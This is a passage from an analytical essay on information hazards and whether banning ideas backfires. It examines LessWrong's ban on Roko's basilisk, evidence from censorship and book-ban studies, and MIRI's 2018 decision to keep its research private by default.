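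Nobody has formally proved which decision theories in this family resist blackmail, and one commenter under Bensinger's post objected that people can't reliably commit to ignoring threats. But even a person who wavers knows far too little about the AI to make its threat worth carrying out.

### The deletion and the ban

Roko published his post on 23 July 2010. Yudkowsky replied with an angry comment, partly in capital letters, in which he called Roko an idiot and told readers not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them. He wrote that he was banning the post so that it would not give people "horrible nightmares" or give distant superintelligences a motive to carry out their blackmail. Roko had reported that someone at the institute already had such nightmares. Yudkowsky was less sure about the blackmail, because he doubted that anyone foolish enough to try thinking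 about such an AI in sufficient detail would know enough to do it.

He deleted the post and the whole discussion under it within four hours, according to *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, a site whose editors have often criticised LessWrong. He wrote in the deletion notice that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He considered this sufficient reason to delete it even if everything in the post was false, "which is hopefully the case".

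Roko deleted his own posts and comments and left, though Yudkowsky had not banned him. He came back briefly in December and wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas. He put the chance that they would harm him at about 1 in 500. His distress is evidence for Yudkowsky's first reason, though by then he had also been publicly scolded.

Yudkowsky gave a fuller explanation on Reddit in 2014. He said he had never thought Roko's version might be right, but had feared that somebody could repair it. He saw no reason to expose people to ideas of this kind, which he thought benefited no one. He had also been shocked that Roko, believing he had found an idea that would get its readers tortured, had promptly posted it on the public internet.

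Several commenters under *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* doubted Yudkowsky's later account of the ban. One thought his 2010 comment showed that he was scared, and asked whether he was lying when he denied having believed the argument. Another wondered how anger could explain a ban that lasted for years. The 2010 comment fits his account fairly well, because it combines alarm about a class of ideas with doubt that anyone knew enough to be in danger. But he wrote the account four years later, after the affair had embarrassed him. Fear of a repaired version of the argument also probably explains the length of the ban better than anger does.

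### Should a pure hazard go, however unlikely?

Yudkowsky called such ideas "pure infohazards", meaning they could only do harm. He thought a moderator should remove a pure hazard regardless of the probability of harm. Suppose a post has a probability p of causing a harm of size H, leaving it up has a benefit of size B, and removing it has a drawback of size C. Removal is right if pH > B + C. If B and C are both zero, any probability above zero is enough, and Yudkowsky's rule follows. If either is greater than zero, the moderator has to estimate p.

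Roko's post had some benefit, because he was criticising a goal that people at the institute were considering for an AI. One sceptical commenter argued that members ought to debate a possible catastrophic flaw openly, so that they could either refute the criticism or abandon the design. Another commenter also thought the ban was a mistake but disagreed with this reason for opposing it, saying that Roko should have raised the argument in private if it was dangerous, and that otherwise it was just a bad argument and not important. The same commenter added that Roko could have made his objection without the blackmail scenario, by saying that an AI devoted to the greater good might commit atrocities for its sake.

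The sceptic answered that there was no private list of everyone who might one day build such an AI. That is true, but Roko was an intern at the institute at the time, and the people whose proposal he was criticising worked there, so he could have gone to them first. The post had some value as criticism, but less than its defenders claimed, because most of that value did not depend on frightening anyone.

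A worse problem is that the rule ignores probability. People can think of endless frightening ideas with no obvious use, and someone clever might conceivably fix the flaws in any of them. One such idea is an AI that punishes moderators for deleting posts. Without some estimate of likelihood, a moderator has no more reason to fear Roko's AI than this one.

Another commenter defended Yudkowsky as a safety engineer who guards against faults he can't yet see, and claimed that German nuclear power stations train even desk workers to avoid paper cuts. A critic replied that programmers find more faults in code when they publish it. The defender thought that public debate was more like running untested code than inspecting it. The obvious compromise, which neither analogy covers, was to delete the post and ask a few people who understood decision theory to look for a repaired version in private.

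The readers' distress was a better reason for the deletion, because it was real whether or not the argument worked. A warning might have protected most of them. But some people can't resist a post that claims to be dangerous, and a reader who accepted Roko's premises could not have tested those premises without taking the risk. It was reasonable to remove the post while people calmed down, but not to forbid members to discuss it for five years, because the ban also covered replies that could have reassured the distressed readers.

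### How outsiders filled the silence

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a passage to RationalWiki's article about LessWrong. The editor described an idea so horrible that Yudkowsky had to censor it for the sake of everyone's sanity, and added, "Yes they really do believe that." The passage later grew into a separate article, which was the main source on the affair for several years. LessWrong members who knew that most of the forum's members had rejected the argument could not say so there without breaking the rule.

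The ban was hardest on the people it was meant to protect. Roko's deleted thread contained extensive refutations, as did many later discussions that moderators removed. Frightened LessWrong readers began to email the editors of RationalWiki, a site that mocked LessWrong, because almost nobody else on the internet was discussing the subject. The editors say in *Roko's basilisk* that they created the article for this reason, and it includes advice for anyone worried about the idea.

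In June 2014 a post on the community site MetaFilter, *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014), repeated RationalWiki's account and said that Yudkowsky thought the basilisk would not work but would not explain why, since he did not consider discussing it provably safe. A month later, in Slate, David Auerbach called the argument "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". He wrote that at least some LessWrong members accepted all of its premises, which made it forbidden knowledge for them. Bensinger objected that Auerbach never established how many members believed it, if any did.

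Bensinger also traced how one mistake spread. RationalWiki's article introduced the basilisk as an argument people used to solicit donations or support, but gave no example of anyone using it that way. Other publications repeated the claim. Business Insider, for instance, concluded that people had better help the robots. Bensinger still put much of the blame on LessWrong's moderators, because the ban had left journalists to piece the story together from rumours and fragments of old threads.

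The outsiders' inference had some basis, however. People rarely forbid an argument they consider harmless, so a ban is some evidence that whoever imposed it sees a danger. One critic under Bensinger's post said LessWrong's members had not believed the basilisk but had found it plausible when they should have found it ridiculous. Yudkowsky later said something similar about himself.

In a 2016 survey of LessWrong's readers, 1,469 people answered a question about whether Roko's argument was correct. Of these, 72% said no, 5% said yes, and 23% called it correct but did not think its conclusions applied, for other reasons. Some of the 5% were probably joking or confused, since eight of the 75 people who said yes had also said they didn't know what the argument was.

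About a fifth of the survey's respondents had felt some anxiety about the basilisk, but 94% had never worried for longer than an hour. Twenty-five people had worried for a week or more, six of them for at least nine months. These results suggest that the idea barely troubled most people but seriously distressed a few. The respondents chose to take part, however, so the shares may not hold for all readers, and anyone whom the idea had driven away from the community was less likely to answer.

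These answers didn't settle the matter for outsiders. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), a post on Freethought Blogs, says it is still unclear how seriously LessWrong's members took the idea.

### Explaining a ban without describing the idea

Yudkowsky could have corrected the record earlier, but his own rule discouraged him. Showing that an idea is harmless requires describing it and explaining where it fails, which may help a reader repair it. In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote that experts on a hazard of this kind should never discuss it, not even to explain why a particular version doesn't work. He gave his refutation on Reddit with some reluctance, and he withheld other objections in case the published ones turned out to be flawed.

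The policy is consistent, but outsiders can't tell a moderator who has a good refutation and won't publish it from one who has none. Frightened readers have to take the moderator's word that the danger is small, even though the ban itself suggests that it is serious.

A moderator can easily solve part of this problem by saying what they believe about an idea without describing it. Yudkowsky explained in his notice that the post had harmed some readers, but his only comment on the argument itself was that he hoped it was false. He could have added that he thought it was wrong and did not want anyone to try to improve it. He later counted a similar omission among his errors, saying he should have made it absolutely clear, with lengthy disclaimers, that the reason for his anger was not that he thought Roko was right. He also said that he had "very foolishly" yelled at Roko, and according to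 RationalWiki's article he called removing the post "a huge mistake".

A disclaimer would have answered the journalists, but readers distressed by the argument needed to hear what was wrong with it. The moderators could have named someone to explain the refutation privately to worried readers who wrote in, which would have been a form of managed access. RationalWiki's editors ended up doing something similar by email.

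### How attention grew

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2010 | Yudkowsky deletes the post and bans the subject |
| Around late 2010 | An editor adds the affair to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong |
| February 2011 | A member first uses the name "Roko's basilisk" for what people had been calling "the Forbidden Post" |
| July 2012 | The news site BetaBeat covers LessWrong's members, who still avoid speaking of the idea aloud |
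| Late 2012 | Google searches for "Roko's basilisk" begin to rise |
| About the start of 2013 | Yudkowsky joins an uncensored discussion on Reddit |
| June and July 2014 | The MetaFilter post and the Slate article appear |
| November 2014 | The webcomic xkcd mentions the basilisk |
| October 2015 | LessWrong ends the ban |

Searches for the name began to rise more than two years after the deletion, so the ban did not cause an immediate rush of curiosity. It seems to have drawn attention more slowly, by leaving the subject to RationalWiki, whose article journalists then used as a source. That article notes that LessWrong's members had posted plenty of other strange extrapolations of the forum's ideas, and that almost all of them got downvotes and no further attention. This comparison suggests that the ban mattered a good deal. But the basilisk is also an unusually good story, with a threat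 addressed to the reader personally, and it might have spread without the ban.

The ban did not stop LessWrong members from learning about the argument elsewhere. In the 2016 survey, only about a fifth of the people who said where they had read it named Roko's original post. Nearly as many named RationalWiki, and others had found it on Reddit or heard about it from friends.

The ban was meant to discourage blackmail by imaginary agents, but some members opposed it from the start. In December 2010 one of them attempted blackmail himself, threatening to make a global catastrophe slightly more likely every time he saw the moderators censor a post. He planned to email right-wing bloggers, which he thought might lead to harmful regulation. Yudkowsky didn't give in.

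The xkcd comic was about the AI-box experiment, in which a person playing an AI tries to persuade someone to let it out of confinement, and mentioned the basilisk only in its hover text. In a LessWrong discussion of the comic, *xkcd on the AI box experiment* (2014), members noted that RationalWiki's page topped Google's results and asked for an official LessWrong page. One complained that LessWrong's position was buried in comments behind long chains of references, which could not compete with a well-formatted article, even a misleading one. Another proposed selling plush basilisks to raise money for MIRI.

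Yudkowsky wrote a twelve-paragraph comment about RationalWiki on Reddit's xkcd forum, although nobody there had mentioned the site. The moderators temporarily removed it. In the LessWrong discussion, he also had to defend more recent bans. A few months earlier, he had expelled people from LessWrong's Facebook group without telling them why, and several had taken part in threads about the Slate article. He explained that he had been removing everyone who made more than one stupid comment, and that mockery of the basilisk was only one of his targets. One expelled member asked what he had said that was so stupid. Yudkowsky may have had good reasons for the expulsions, but because he gave none at the time, he invited the same suspicion as in 2010.

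On 5 October 2015 Bensinger announced that the ban was no longer in effect. LessWrong published a page explaining Roko's argument, the objections to it and the history of the ban. Moderators kept the right to delete especially poor discussions.

By then people elsewhere had been debating the basilisk for years. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, by the anthropologist Beth Singler, cites an August 2015 thread in a Reddit forum devoted to the basilisk, where someone was still proposing a way to slay it. The popular science site IFLScience has continued to advertise the basilisk as a banned thought experiment that people might regret reading about. The ban has become part of the idea's appeal, and ending the ban could not change that.

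### Whether a quiet deletion would have worked

This single incident on one forum, involving a strange idea and a furious moderator, can't show how often bans fail. Wider evidence on prohibitions is a better guide. One commenter under *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* pointed out that the famous cases are a biased sample, because nobody hears about censorship when it succeeds, which is perhaps 99% of the time.

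The commenter's evidence came from Reddit, where moderators delete comments silently. The person who wrote a deleted comment can still see it and usually assumes that nobody wanted to reply. A program on one large Reddit forum reportedly removed every post about Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. LessWrong ran on software derived from Reddit's, so its moderators could presumably have deleted comments silently too.

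Others replied that an active member would become suspicious if everyone suddenly stopped answering them. The commenter conceded that people notice when a moderator removes something large, such as a whole post that many have already seen. Roko's post fit that description, and he was one of the forum's more prolific writers. Silent deletion also has a moral drawback, since it deceives the people it affects and leaves them no decision to appeal.

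Bensinger thought Yudkowsky had handled the post badly whether or not it seemed dangerous. If it seemed possible to fix Roko's argument, Yudkowsky should not have scolded him publicly. If it did not seem possible, either at first or after some analysis, continuing the ban was a poor way to teach people to be careful with real hazards. Yudkowsky could have privately asked Roko to take the post down. Roko might well have agreed, since he soon deleted everything he had written on the site.

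## Whether prohibitions increase interest

Most prohibitions reduce the number of people who see the forbidden material. Researchers have also measured increases in interest, mainly after bans that many people noticed and could easily get around. They studied American students and library borrowers and Chinese internet users, so the results may not apply to AI researchers.

### Reactance in the laboratory

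Psychologists call the urge to regain a lost freedom "reactance", a term from J. W. Brehm's 1966 theory. The theory predicts that people who expect to hear a speech will want to hear it more if somebody forbids it. A rival explanation is that people dislike the censor and side with whatever the censor opposes. In 1973 Stephen Worchel and Susan Arnold tried to separate the two explanations by telling students that either a popular or an unpopular group had censored a speech. The students wanted to hear the speech more in both cases, as reactance theory predicts.

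*The Effects of Censorship on Attitude Change* (Worchel, Arnold and Baker, 1975) repeated the test with more varied conditions. The researchers invited 194 psychology students at the University of North Carolina, in groups of three to five, to hear a tape. The tape argued either for keeping police off campus, which the students generally opposed, or for mixed dormitories, which they generally supported. The experimenter then said he couldn't play it because an outside group had objected. He told some students that the group was the campus YM-YWCA, which they liked, and others that it was the John Birch Society, a right-wing organisation they disliked. In half the conditions, he added that the group had just completed a two-year study of the subject and wanted the speech withheld until it had analysed the results.

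Students rated their desire to hear the tape from 1 (very much) to 21 (very little). Those who still expected to hear the dormitory speech gave an average rating of 10.5. Interest was much higher in seven of the eight censored conditions, where the averages were between 4.8 and 5.9. The exception was the speech against campus police when the YM-YWCA had supposedly studied the subject. Those students gave an average rating of 13.9, showing significantly less interest than students whose tape was not censored. Interest fell only when students liked the censor, believed it had expertise and already disagreed with the speech.

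Students in the exceptional condition reacted in the opposite way to other students, although they had thought the YM-YWCA's reasons no better. Worchel and colleagues concluded that a censor would gain nothing by explaining its reasons. This goes beyond the evidence, because the experiment never compared a ban that came with good reasons against the same ban without them. The finding that censorship made the YM-YWCA less popular in every condition except that one is better supported.

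Only six small groups took part in each condition, so the exception depends on about two dozen students. No group had its tape cancelled for an innocent reason, such as a broken recorder, so some of the increase may have been ordinary disappointment. The students also only filled in a questionnaire and never had to look for the tape, and people often say they want things they would not make an effort to find.

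### China's block on Instagram

Internet censorship in China shows how many people make the effort to get round a prohibition. The government's "Great Firewall" blocks many foreign websites, but people can bypass it with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a computer abroad. On 29 September 2014, three days after protests began in Hong Kong, the government suddenly blocked the photo-sharing service Instagram. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), cited in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018), studied the consequences.

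Hobbs and Roberts collected 419,279 Instagram posts from September and October that users had tagged with a location in mainland China. After the block, users there needed a VPN to post. The average number of users posting each day in the sample fell from 6,368 to 3,376, a drop of 47%. Instagram itself therefore showed no Streisand effect, since the block drove users away and did not attract many new ones.

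The other 53% got around the firewall. VPN Express went from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the sixth the next day. A VPN also let people open everything else the government had blocked. People in mainland China created Twitter accounts at a rate more than 600% higher on the day of the block, although the government had blocked Twitter since 2009. Readers also turned to blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages, including pages on the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown that were unrelated to that week's news.

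Hobbs and Roberts call this a "gateway effect". It does not depend on anger at the censor or curiosity about what the censor is hiding. Most of the new Twitter users seem to have wanted entertainment, since almost 80% of the accounts they first followed belonged to artists, entertainers or athletes. The Hong Kong protests seem unlikely to explain the surge, because Twitter use in the mainland had not risen noticeably in the first two days of the protests, and there was no similar jump in Hong Kong, where Instagram still worked.

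Some of the effect lasted. When the dissident Liu Xiaobo died in 2017, Hobbs and Roberts checked when the Twitter users discussing him had joined. About three times as many had joined in the week after the block as normal sign-up rates would predict. However, total sign-ups that week were about six times the usual number, so people who joined then were only about half as likely to discuss him as people who joined in a normal week.

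Crises, like new bans, can lead people to start evading censorship. *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) found that the pandemic did this because people follow the news more closely in a crisis. If a government imposes a ban during a crisis, some of the interest that follows may come from the crisis itself.

### Book bans in American libraries

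American book bans are a better test of the Streisand effect, because a curious reader can usually get the book from another library or a shop. *Book Bans in American Libraries* (Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues, 2025) uses a large library supplier's monthly lending figures for 38 states from January 2021 to June 2022. The data include 468 books that school districts or public libraries had banned. The study compares how lending of each book changed after its first ban with the change over the same period for 349 other books, which had been about as popular beforehand but dealt with different subjects.

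Lending of the 25 books with the most bans rose by 12% relative to the comparison books in the six months after the first ban. It rose by about 11% even in states that had no bans. For the other 443 banned books, the estimated increase was about 1%, too small to distinguish from zero.

Among the 25, lending rose by roughly 25% for books by authors who had published fewer books and didn't change for books by more experienced authors. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found a similar difference when they divided the books by how often people had seen them mentioned on Twitter, with lending up roughly 25% for the more visible half and almost unchanged for the rest. Both results suggest that a ban works mainly as publicity, which helps authors less when readers already know them.

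The 12% figure may overstate the effect of a ban alone. Some books joined the list of the 25 most banned because of bans after their first. If news coverage of a book led to both more borrowing and more bans, the increase partly reflects the coverage. The lending figures also cover whole states, so they can't show what happened at the libraries that removed the books. Children who depended on a school library may have read the banned books less.

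A second group of researchers, Spoon, Langrock and colleagues (2023), found no evidence at the national level that book bans either increased interest in individual books or effectively censored them. Interest within states was also largely unaffected, according to *Book bans in political context*, a summary by Incite at Columbia University of the study the group published the following year. The researchers measured interest partly by Google searches, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Most U.S. Book Bans Target Children's Literature Featuring Diverse Characters*. Many of the banned books were children's books that had never been popular. Katherine Spoon told the University of Colorado Boulder that she doubted many people knew about the bans, because they weren't reading the books to begin with.

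The two groups agree that the typical banned book gains few or no readers. They disagree about a small number of famous titles, and an average across all banned books can easily hide an increase in readers for those titles.

### When people don't want the information

Chen and Yang tested demand for censored news directly. They recruited 1,800 university students in Beijing, although the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* gives the number as 1,400. They gave a random selection of the students 18 months of free access to a tool for getting round the firewall. Nearly half never used it, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

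Price can't explain much of this, since such tools cost no more than $25 a month and some were free. Fear of punishment is also an unlikely explanation, because students who received small incentives to visit Western news sites for four months kept reading them after the incentives ended. By the end of the experiment, about 23% of the newly exposed students were paying for their own access. Chen and Yang think students had underestimated the value of foreign news until they read some.

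The information did not spread far between students. If one student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate was on average 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. Chen and Yang calculated that this was too little for the news to reach most students unless many more of them began reading foreign news themselves.

These students had gained access to sites they did not usually visit, whereas Instagram's users had lost something many of them opened every day. This probably explains why the students showed so little interest in a free tool, while so many Instagram users looked for VPNs after the sudden block.

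Low demand also explains why a censor can succeed without forbidding anything. Chen and Yang cite research by Margaret Roberts, who also co-wrote the Instagram study, on how China's censors use small obstacles such as slow connections. Readers are impatient, so these can turn many of them away, particularly if they don't realise a censor is responsible. Hobbs and Roberts estimated that, before the Instagram block, about 0.026% of mainland internet users posted on Twitter each day, compared with 1.7% in Hong Kong. Most people on the mainland did not use VPNs, even though they were cheap and the government did not punish people for using them.

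### Why famous cases mislead

Stories about bans that backfired are easy to find. *Inhibition of Publication and Its Results*, a note from October 1877, reports that a book in England had sold 500 copies before the authorities prosecuted it and 125,000 since. In the 1980s, Peter Wright's *Spycatcher* became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Bostrom calls the book "rather dull", which suggests many people bought it because of the ban.

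Such cases prove that bans can backfire, but not how often they do. As a commenter on the basilisk ban pointed out, nobody hears about the censorship that succeeds. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 bans backfire. If newspapers report half of these, but only one in a thousand of the bans that work, readers will hear of ten failures and about one success. They will conclude that roughly 90% of bans backfire, when the true figure is 2%.

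The library figures show the same bias on a small scale. Across all 468 books, the average increase in reading was 1.6%, barely distinguishable from zero, but someone who examined only the 25 most banned would conclude that bans increase reading.

To find out whether prohibitions increase interest, researchers would need to start from a complete list of restrictions and measure what happened to each. Nobody has such a list for AI research. The ban on discussing Roko's basilisk is well known because it failed, and a laboratory that keeps a result secret has no reason to publish that it succeeded.

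### When a ban is likelier to backfire

A ban keeps some readers away and may attract others. Suppose N people would have seen the material without a ban, the ban stops a fraction f of them, and it attracts M new people. The audience grows only if M > fN.

Instagram had millions of users in China, and the block stopped about 47% of them, so even a large number of curious newcomers could not have made up the loss. An obscure book has few readers to begin with. If only a few libraries remove it, most of those readers can still get it, and a little publicity is enough to increase its readership. Roko's basilisk also had a small audience at first, and anyone who had read the argument could repeat it on another site.

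A ban is therefore more likely to backfire when copies are easy to find, because f is then low, and when many people notice the ban, because M is then high. The library study supports both conditions, since the bans were local and only the most visible books gained readers. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the results might not apply to a national ban.

Losing something familiar gives people a reason to look for a way round the ban. Hobbs and Roberts expect gateway effects mainly when a block is sudden, people have no good substitute and they are unlikely to be punished for evading it. China's government blocked Google more slowly, interfering with the service from 2010 but not blocking it completely until 2014, so users had years to get used to something else.

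There is weaker evidence that a ban provokes more interest if it looks unfair. In the 1975 experiment, interest rose about as much when a popular group censored the speech as when an unpopular one did, except in one unusual condition. Unfairness may matter more because it gives opponents a reason to publicise the ban. Hobbs and Roberts note that this kind of backlash often requires an organised opposition that can tell the public what the government has done.

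Governments try to avoid a backlash by hiding censorship or blaming it on something else, according to research by Jansen and Martin that Hobbs and Roberts cite. These tactics reduce M, but they work by deceiving people. A research organisation that used them would risk losing its colleagues' trust, which it needs for them to accept its judgement that something is dangerous.

### Warnings as attention hazards

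A warning can also draw attention to something dangerous without forbidding anything. Al-Qaeda is said to have started its biological programme because Americans were worried about bioterrorism. Those Americans were not hiding anything, so reactance can't explain al-Qaeda's interest.

Warnings narrow an attacker's search for a method. Bostrom adds that the more accurately defenders identify their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions may be to an attacker.

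Chen and Yang's experiment provides some indirect evidence that guidance matters. Free access to foreign news had little effect on students until the researchers directed them to particular sites. Yang's advice to opponents of censorship, quoted in a summary by the American Economic Association, was "We need to tell people where to look." A public warning about a weapon also shows people where to look. The comparison is loose, because the students received incentives and were reading the news, whereas an attacker would need skill and materials as well as an idea.

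Secrecy can alert experts to important research, as it did when Flyorov noticed that uranium papers had disappeared from the journals. A rival learns more from such a gap when the secrecy is more selective. Suppose a rival thinks a line of research has a 5% chance of being important. If a laboratory conceals half of its important results but only 5% of its unimportant ones, a concealed result has about a 34% chance of being important. If the laboratory also conceals a quarter of its unimportant results, the figure is below 10%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a broad rule reveals less than a series of individual decisions, though it also withholds much more harmless work.

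Another risk of announcing secrecy publicly is that journalists will report it as news. They did so in 2019, when OpenAI said it would withhold the full version of its language model GPT-2.

Bostrom advises that the best response to an information hazard is often "no response". He means that people should often carry on as though the hazard did not exist, because the benefits of information may far outweigh the harm. His advice is about information hazards in general, not attention hazards in particular. Someone who follows it will publish an ordinary paper without withholding it or adding a dramatic warning. Bostrom adds that some hazards come from partial information, in which case the best response may be to provide more.

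### From citizens to researchers

Small obstacles probably deter researchers less than they deter the general public. Most of the students in Beijing had little interest in foreign politics and plenty of other things to read. But a researcher whose career depends on a problem may spend months on it, and an inconvenient download or a missing paragraph won't make much difference. Obstacles may still stop casual misusers, who are more like the impatient readers in Roberts's research than like a rival laboratory.

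The number of people who become interested is also a poor measure of harm. A 12% increase in library lending means that somewhat more people read a book. A restriction on weapons research may do serious damage if it leads one capable group to the right idea, even if public interest does not change. Conversely, thousands of people may read about a secret method out of curiosity without any of them being able to use it.

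Research communities partly resemble the exceptional condition in the 1975 experiment. The people who ask for a restriction are often respected colleagues with relevant expertise, and their audience may accept their judgement. But interest fell only among students who already disagreed with the speech. Researchers usually want to know a withheld result, so the censor's expertise may not be enough to reduce their interest. LessWrong's members were closer to the students in that condition, because many respected Yudkowsky and most rejected Roko's argument. The outsiders who later spread the story had less reason to trust him.

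The studies of Instagram and library books concern material that people could already get. By contrast, no one has a habit of using an unpublished result, and outsiders have no copies to pass around and may not know that it exists. Reactance and the gateway effect are therefore unlikely to increase interest in it much, although an expert may still notice a gap. Withdrawing a paper that others have already downloaded meets nearly all the conditions that make backfire likely. Before posting the first draft, a group that suspects its work is dangerous should therefore decide whether to withhold it.

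## MIRI's decision to keep its research private by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, worked mainly on alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue the goals people intend. On Thanksgiving Day 2018, it announced a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

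Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, and his colleagues explained the decision in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. Under the policy, whoever wanted to publish a result had to justify doing so, which reversed the scientific norm that Merton had described. Even harmless results would stay private unless someone had a particular reason to release them. Soares was worried about hazards, but he also thought that MIRI would work faster in private.

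Soares called the aim of the research "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. A child who asks what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation is confused in this sense, and so were the best mathematicians of 1700. Soares believed that AI researchers, himself included, were just as confused about what it means to aim a powerful system at a goal. In 2017 MIRI had begun several projects to address this. The most ambitious looked for an alternative to gradient descent, which trains neural networks by adjusting their numbers in small steps to reduce errors. MIRI hoped to find one that produced systems people could understand and direct. Soares described these themes in public but withheld the technical details.

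### Whether alignment research could speed up AI

Soares feared that an insight about alignment might also help people build more capable AI. He used two examples from mathematics to explain when this would happen.

Computers round off many numbers, and the errors can accumulate. Interval arithmetic keeps track of these errors by storing a lower and an upper bound in place of each number. If a number lies between 4 and 9, for example, its square root lies between 2 and 3. The method makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing it would not speed up AI. Soares thought MIRI should distribute insights of this kind as widely as possible.

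Probability theory is a more worrying example. The researchers who discovered machine learning relied on it heavily, even though probability theory can't sort photographs of cats by itself and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking about it much. If MIRI's ideas were like probability theory, other people might use them years later to build systems MIRI had never imagined. Soares thought nobody could tell in advance which kind of insight MIRI would find, so he favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

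This argument shows that harm was possible, but Soares did not estimate how likely it was. MIRI's previous work gave little cause for alarm. MIRI had anxiously checked whether logical induction, a way of assigning sensible probabilities to unproven mathematical statements, was dangerous before releasing it, but in 2018 Soares wrote that machine learning researchers weren't using it. The new work was riskier because MIRI wanted an alternative to gradient descent that was as broadly applicable. MIRI was not trying to beat existing methods on speed, but other people could have tried to improve a working alternative.

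The danger also depends on how soon someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Soares conceded that if existing methods were about to produce AGI, MIRI's ideas would hardly have time to influence anyone's progress. But MIRI's staff disagreed about when it would arrive, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if it came soon.

### Thinking without screening

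Soares also claimed that secrecy helps researchers think freely. He and others at MIRI had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't had time to examine. If researchers expect to publish everything, they must either examine each idea first or avoid any idea that is only probably safe. Soares thought that avoiding such ideas might exclude most of the deep insights MIRI was looking for. When MIRI held retreats where everyone understood that the discussions would stay private, researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely.

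These reports are believable, but they are weak evidence that secrecy improves research. They came from people who already worried about the hazard, and MIRI published no comparison of what the open and closed groups produced. In the closed rooms, researchers also no longer had to worry about how their half-finished ideas would look to outsiders. Soares wrote that this worry took up a surprising amount of mental effort. The retreats therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from no longer having to assess danger.

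MIRI could also have got much of this benefit from a weaker rule, without requiring most results to remain private. Researchers need to be able to discuss an idea with colleagues before anyone considers publishing it. They could do this if MIRI reviewed each result after a year, say, and published it unless somebody objected. Reviews would take time, and some researchers might still hold back if they expected one.

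### Rough ideas and later judgement

MIRI had two other reasons for keeping early work private. Soares compared its ideas to the notes of Michael Faraday, who described electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of observations and diagrams that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists could safely ignore the notes and wait for the equations, and Soares thought most AI researchers could likewise wait for MIRI's conclusions. Readers of MIRI's papers also often misunderstood them, and explaining them took time away from research.

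The comparison also supports the opposite conclusion, because Maxwell found his equations by reading Faraday's work. Rough notes that are useless to nearly everyone may still be valuable to one reader, whom the author may not know. Soares accepted that some people outside MIRI were working on the same problems and that the policy would make collaborating with them harder.

Soares also expected MIRI to make better decisions about release once it had seen where an idea led. It could then share each finding with the public, with other closed research groups, or with nobody. Publication is irreversible, so there is some value in waiting. Suppose a result has probability p of being dangerous, and publishing it does harm H if it is dangerous and brings benefit B if it is safe. If MIRI waits until it knows which is true, it still gets a share s of the benefit if the result is safe. Waiting is better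 if pH > (1 − p)(1 − s)B. If p is 10% and the delay loses a fifth of the benefit, MIRI should wait if H is more than 1.8 times B. If the delay loses half the benefit, H must be more than 4.5 times B.

This calculation assumes that MIRI would eventually learn whether the result was dangerous and that nobody else would publish it first. Soares acknowledged that others might rediscover a withheld result, and that a later release would give people less time to build on it. He also thought MIRI was in a hurry, which makes any delay more harmful.

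| Soares's reason | Hazard or focus | Would it apply to a harmless result? |
|---|---|---|
| Insights may speed up AI capabilities | Hazard | No |
| Researchers think more freely in private | Both | Partly, since they would still worry about how their work looks |
| Rough ideas help few people and take time to explain | Focus | Yes |
| MIRI will judge later what to release | Mostly hazard | Only if MIRI is unsure whom the result would help |

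MIRI's concern for its researchers' focus justifies less secrecy than its concern about hazards. A researcher who doesn't want to spend time on papers can leave them unwritten, or can post rough notes and ignore the replies. Only a hazard, or the need to discuss ideas in private, is a reason to stop a colleague from describing the work to a friend at another laboratory. Because MIRI combined the two kinds of reason, it was hard for outsiders to tell whether an unpublished result was dangerous or merely unfinished. One advantage was that a rival could not conclude from MIRI's silence that a particular result was important.

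### The costs Soares conceded

MIRI said it expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. It would have more trouble attracting and evaluating new researchers. Visitors and outside researchers would give it less useful feedback, and donors would find it harder to know whether its work deserved support. Other groups would make slower progress without its insights, though this didn't worry Soares much. Secrecy would also cause social friction and extra administration. Soares planned to work hard on recruitment but expected MIRI to feel the full effect of most of the other drawbacks. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier, but by 2018 it needed money less urgently and no longer saw outreach as its particular strength.

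MIRI shifted to recruiting in person. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris described interviewing engineers and teaching at workshops on AI risk while also doing nondisclosed research. According to MIRI's review of 2018, it held eight workshops for computer scientists that year. One participant joined the staff, four became interns, and about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year. The workshops let MIRI assess people without publishing its work.

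MIRI received just over $5.1 million in donations in 2018, 12% less than in 2017, and its number of new donors fell by 27%. The policy probably wasn't the main cause, because MIRI announced it in late November and 2017 had been an unusually good year for gifts of cryptocurrency. MIRI later had little trouble raising money from large donors. In 2020 it reported $4.38 million from one foundation, Open Philanthropy, more than two-thirds of the support it listed for the year. It did not hold a formal fundraiser that winter.

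### How MIRI explained the policy

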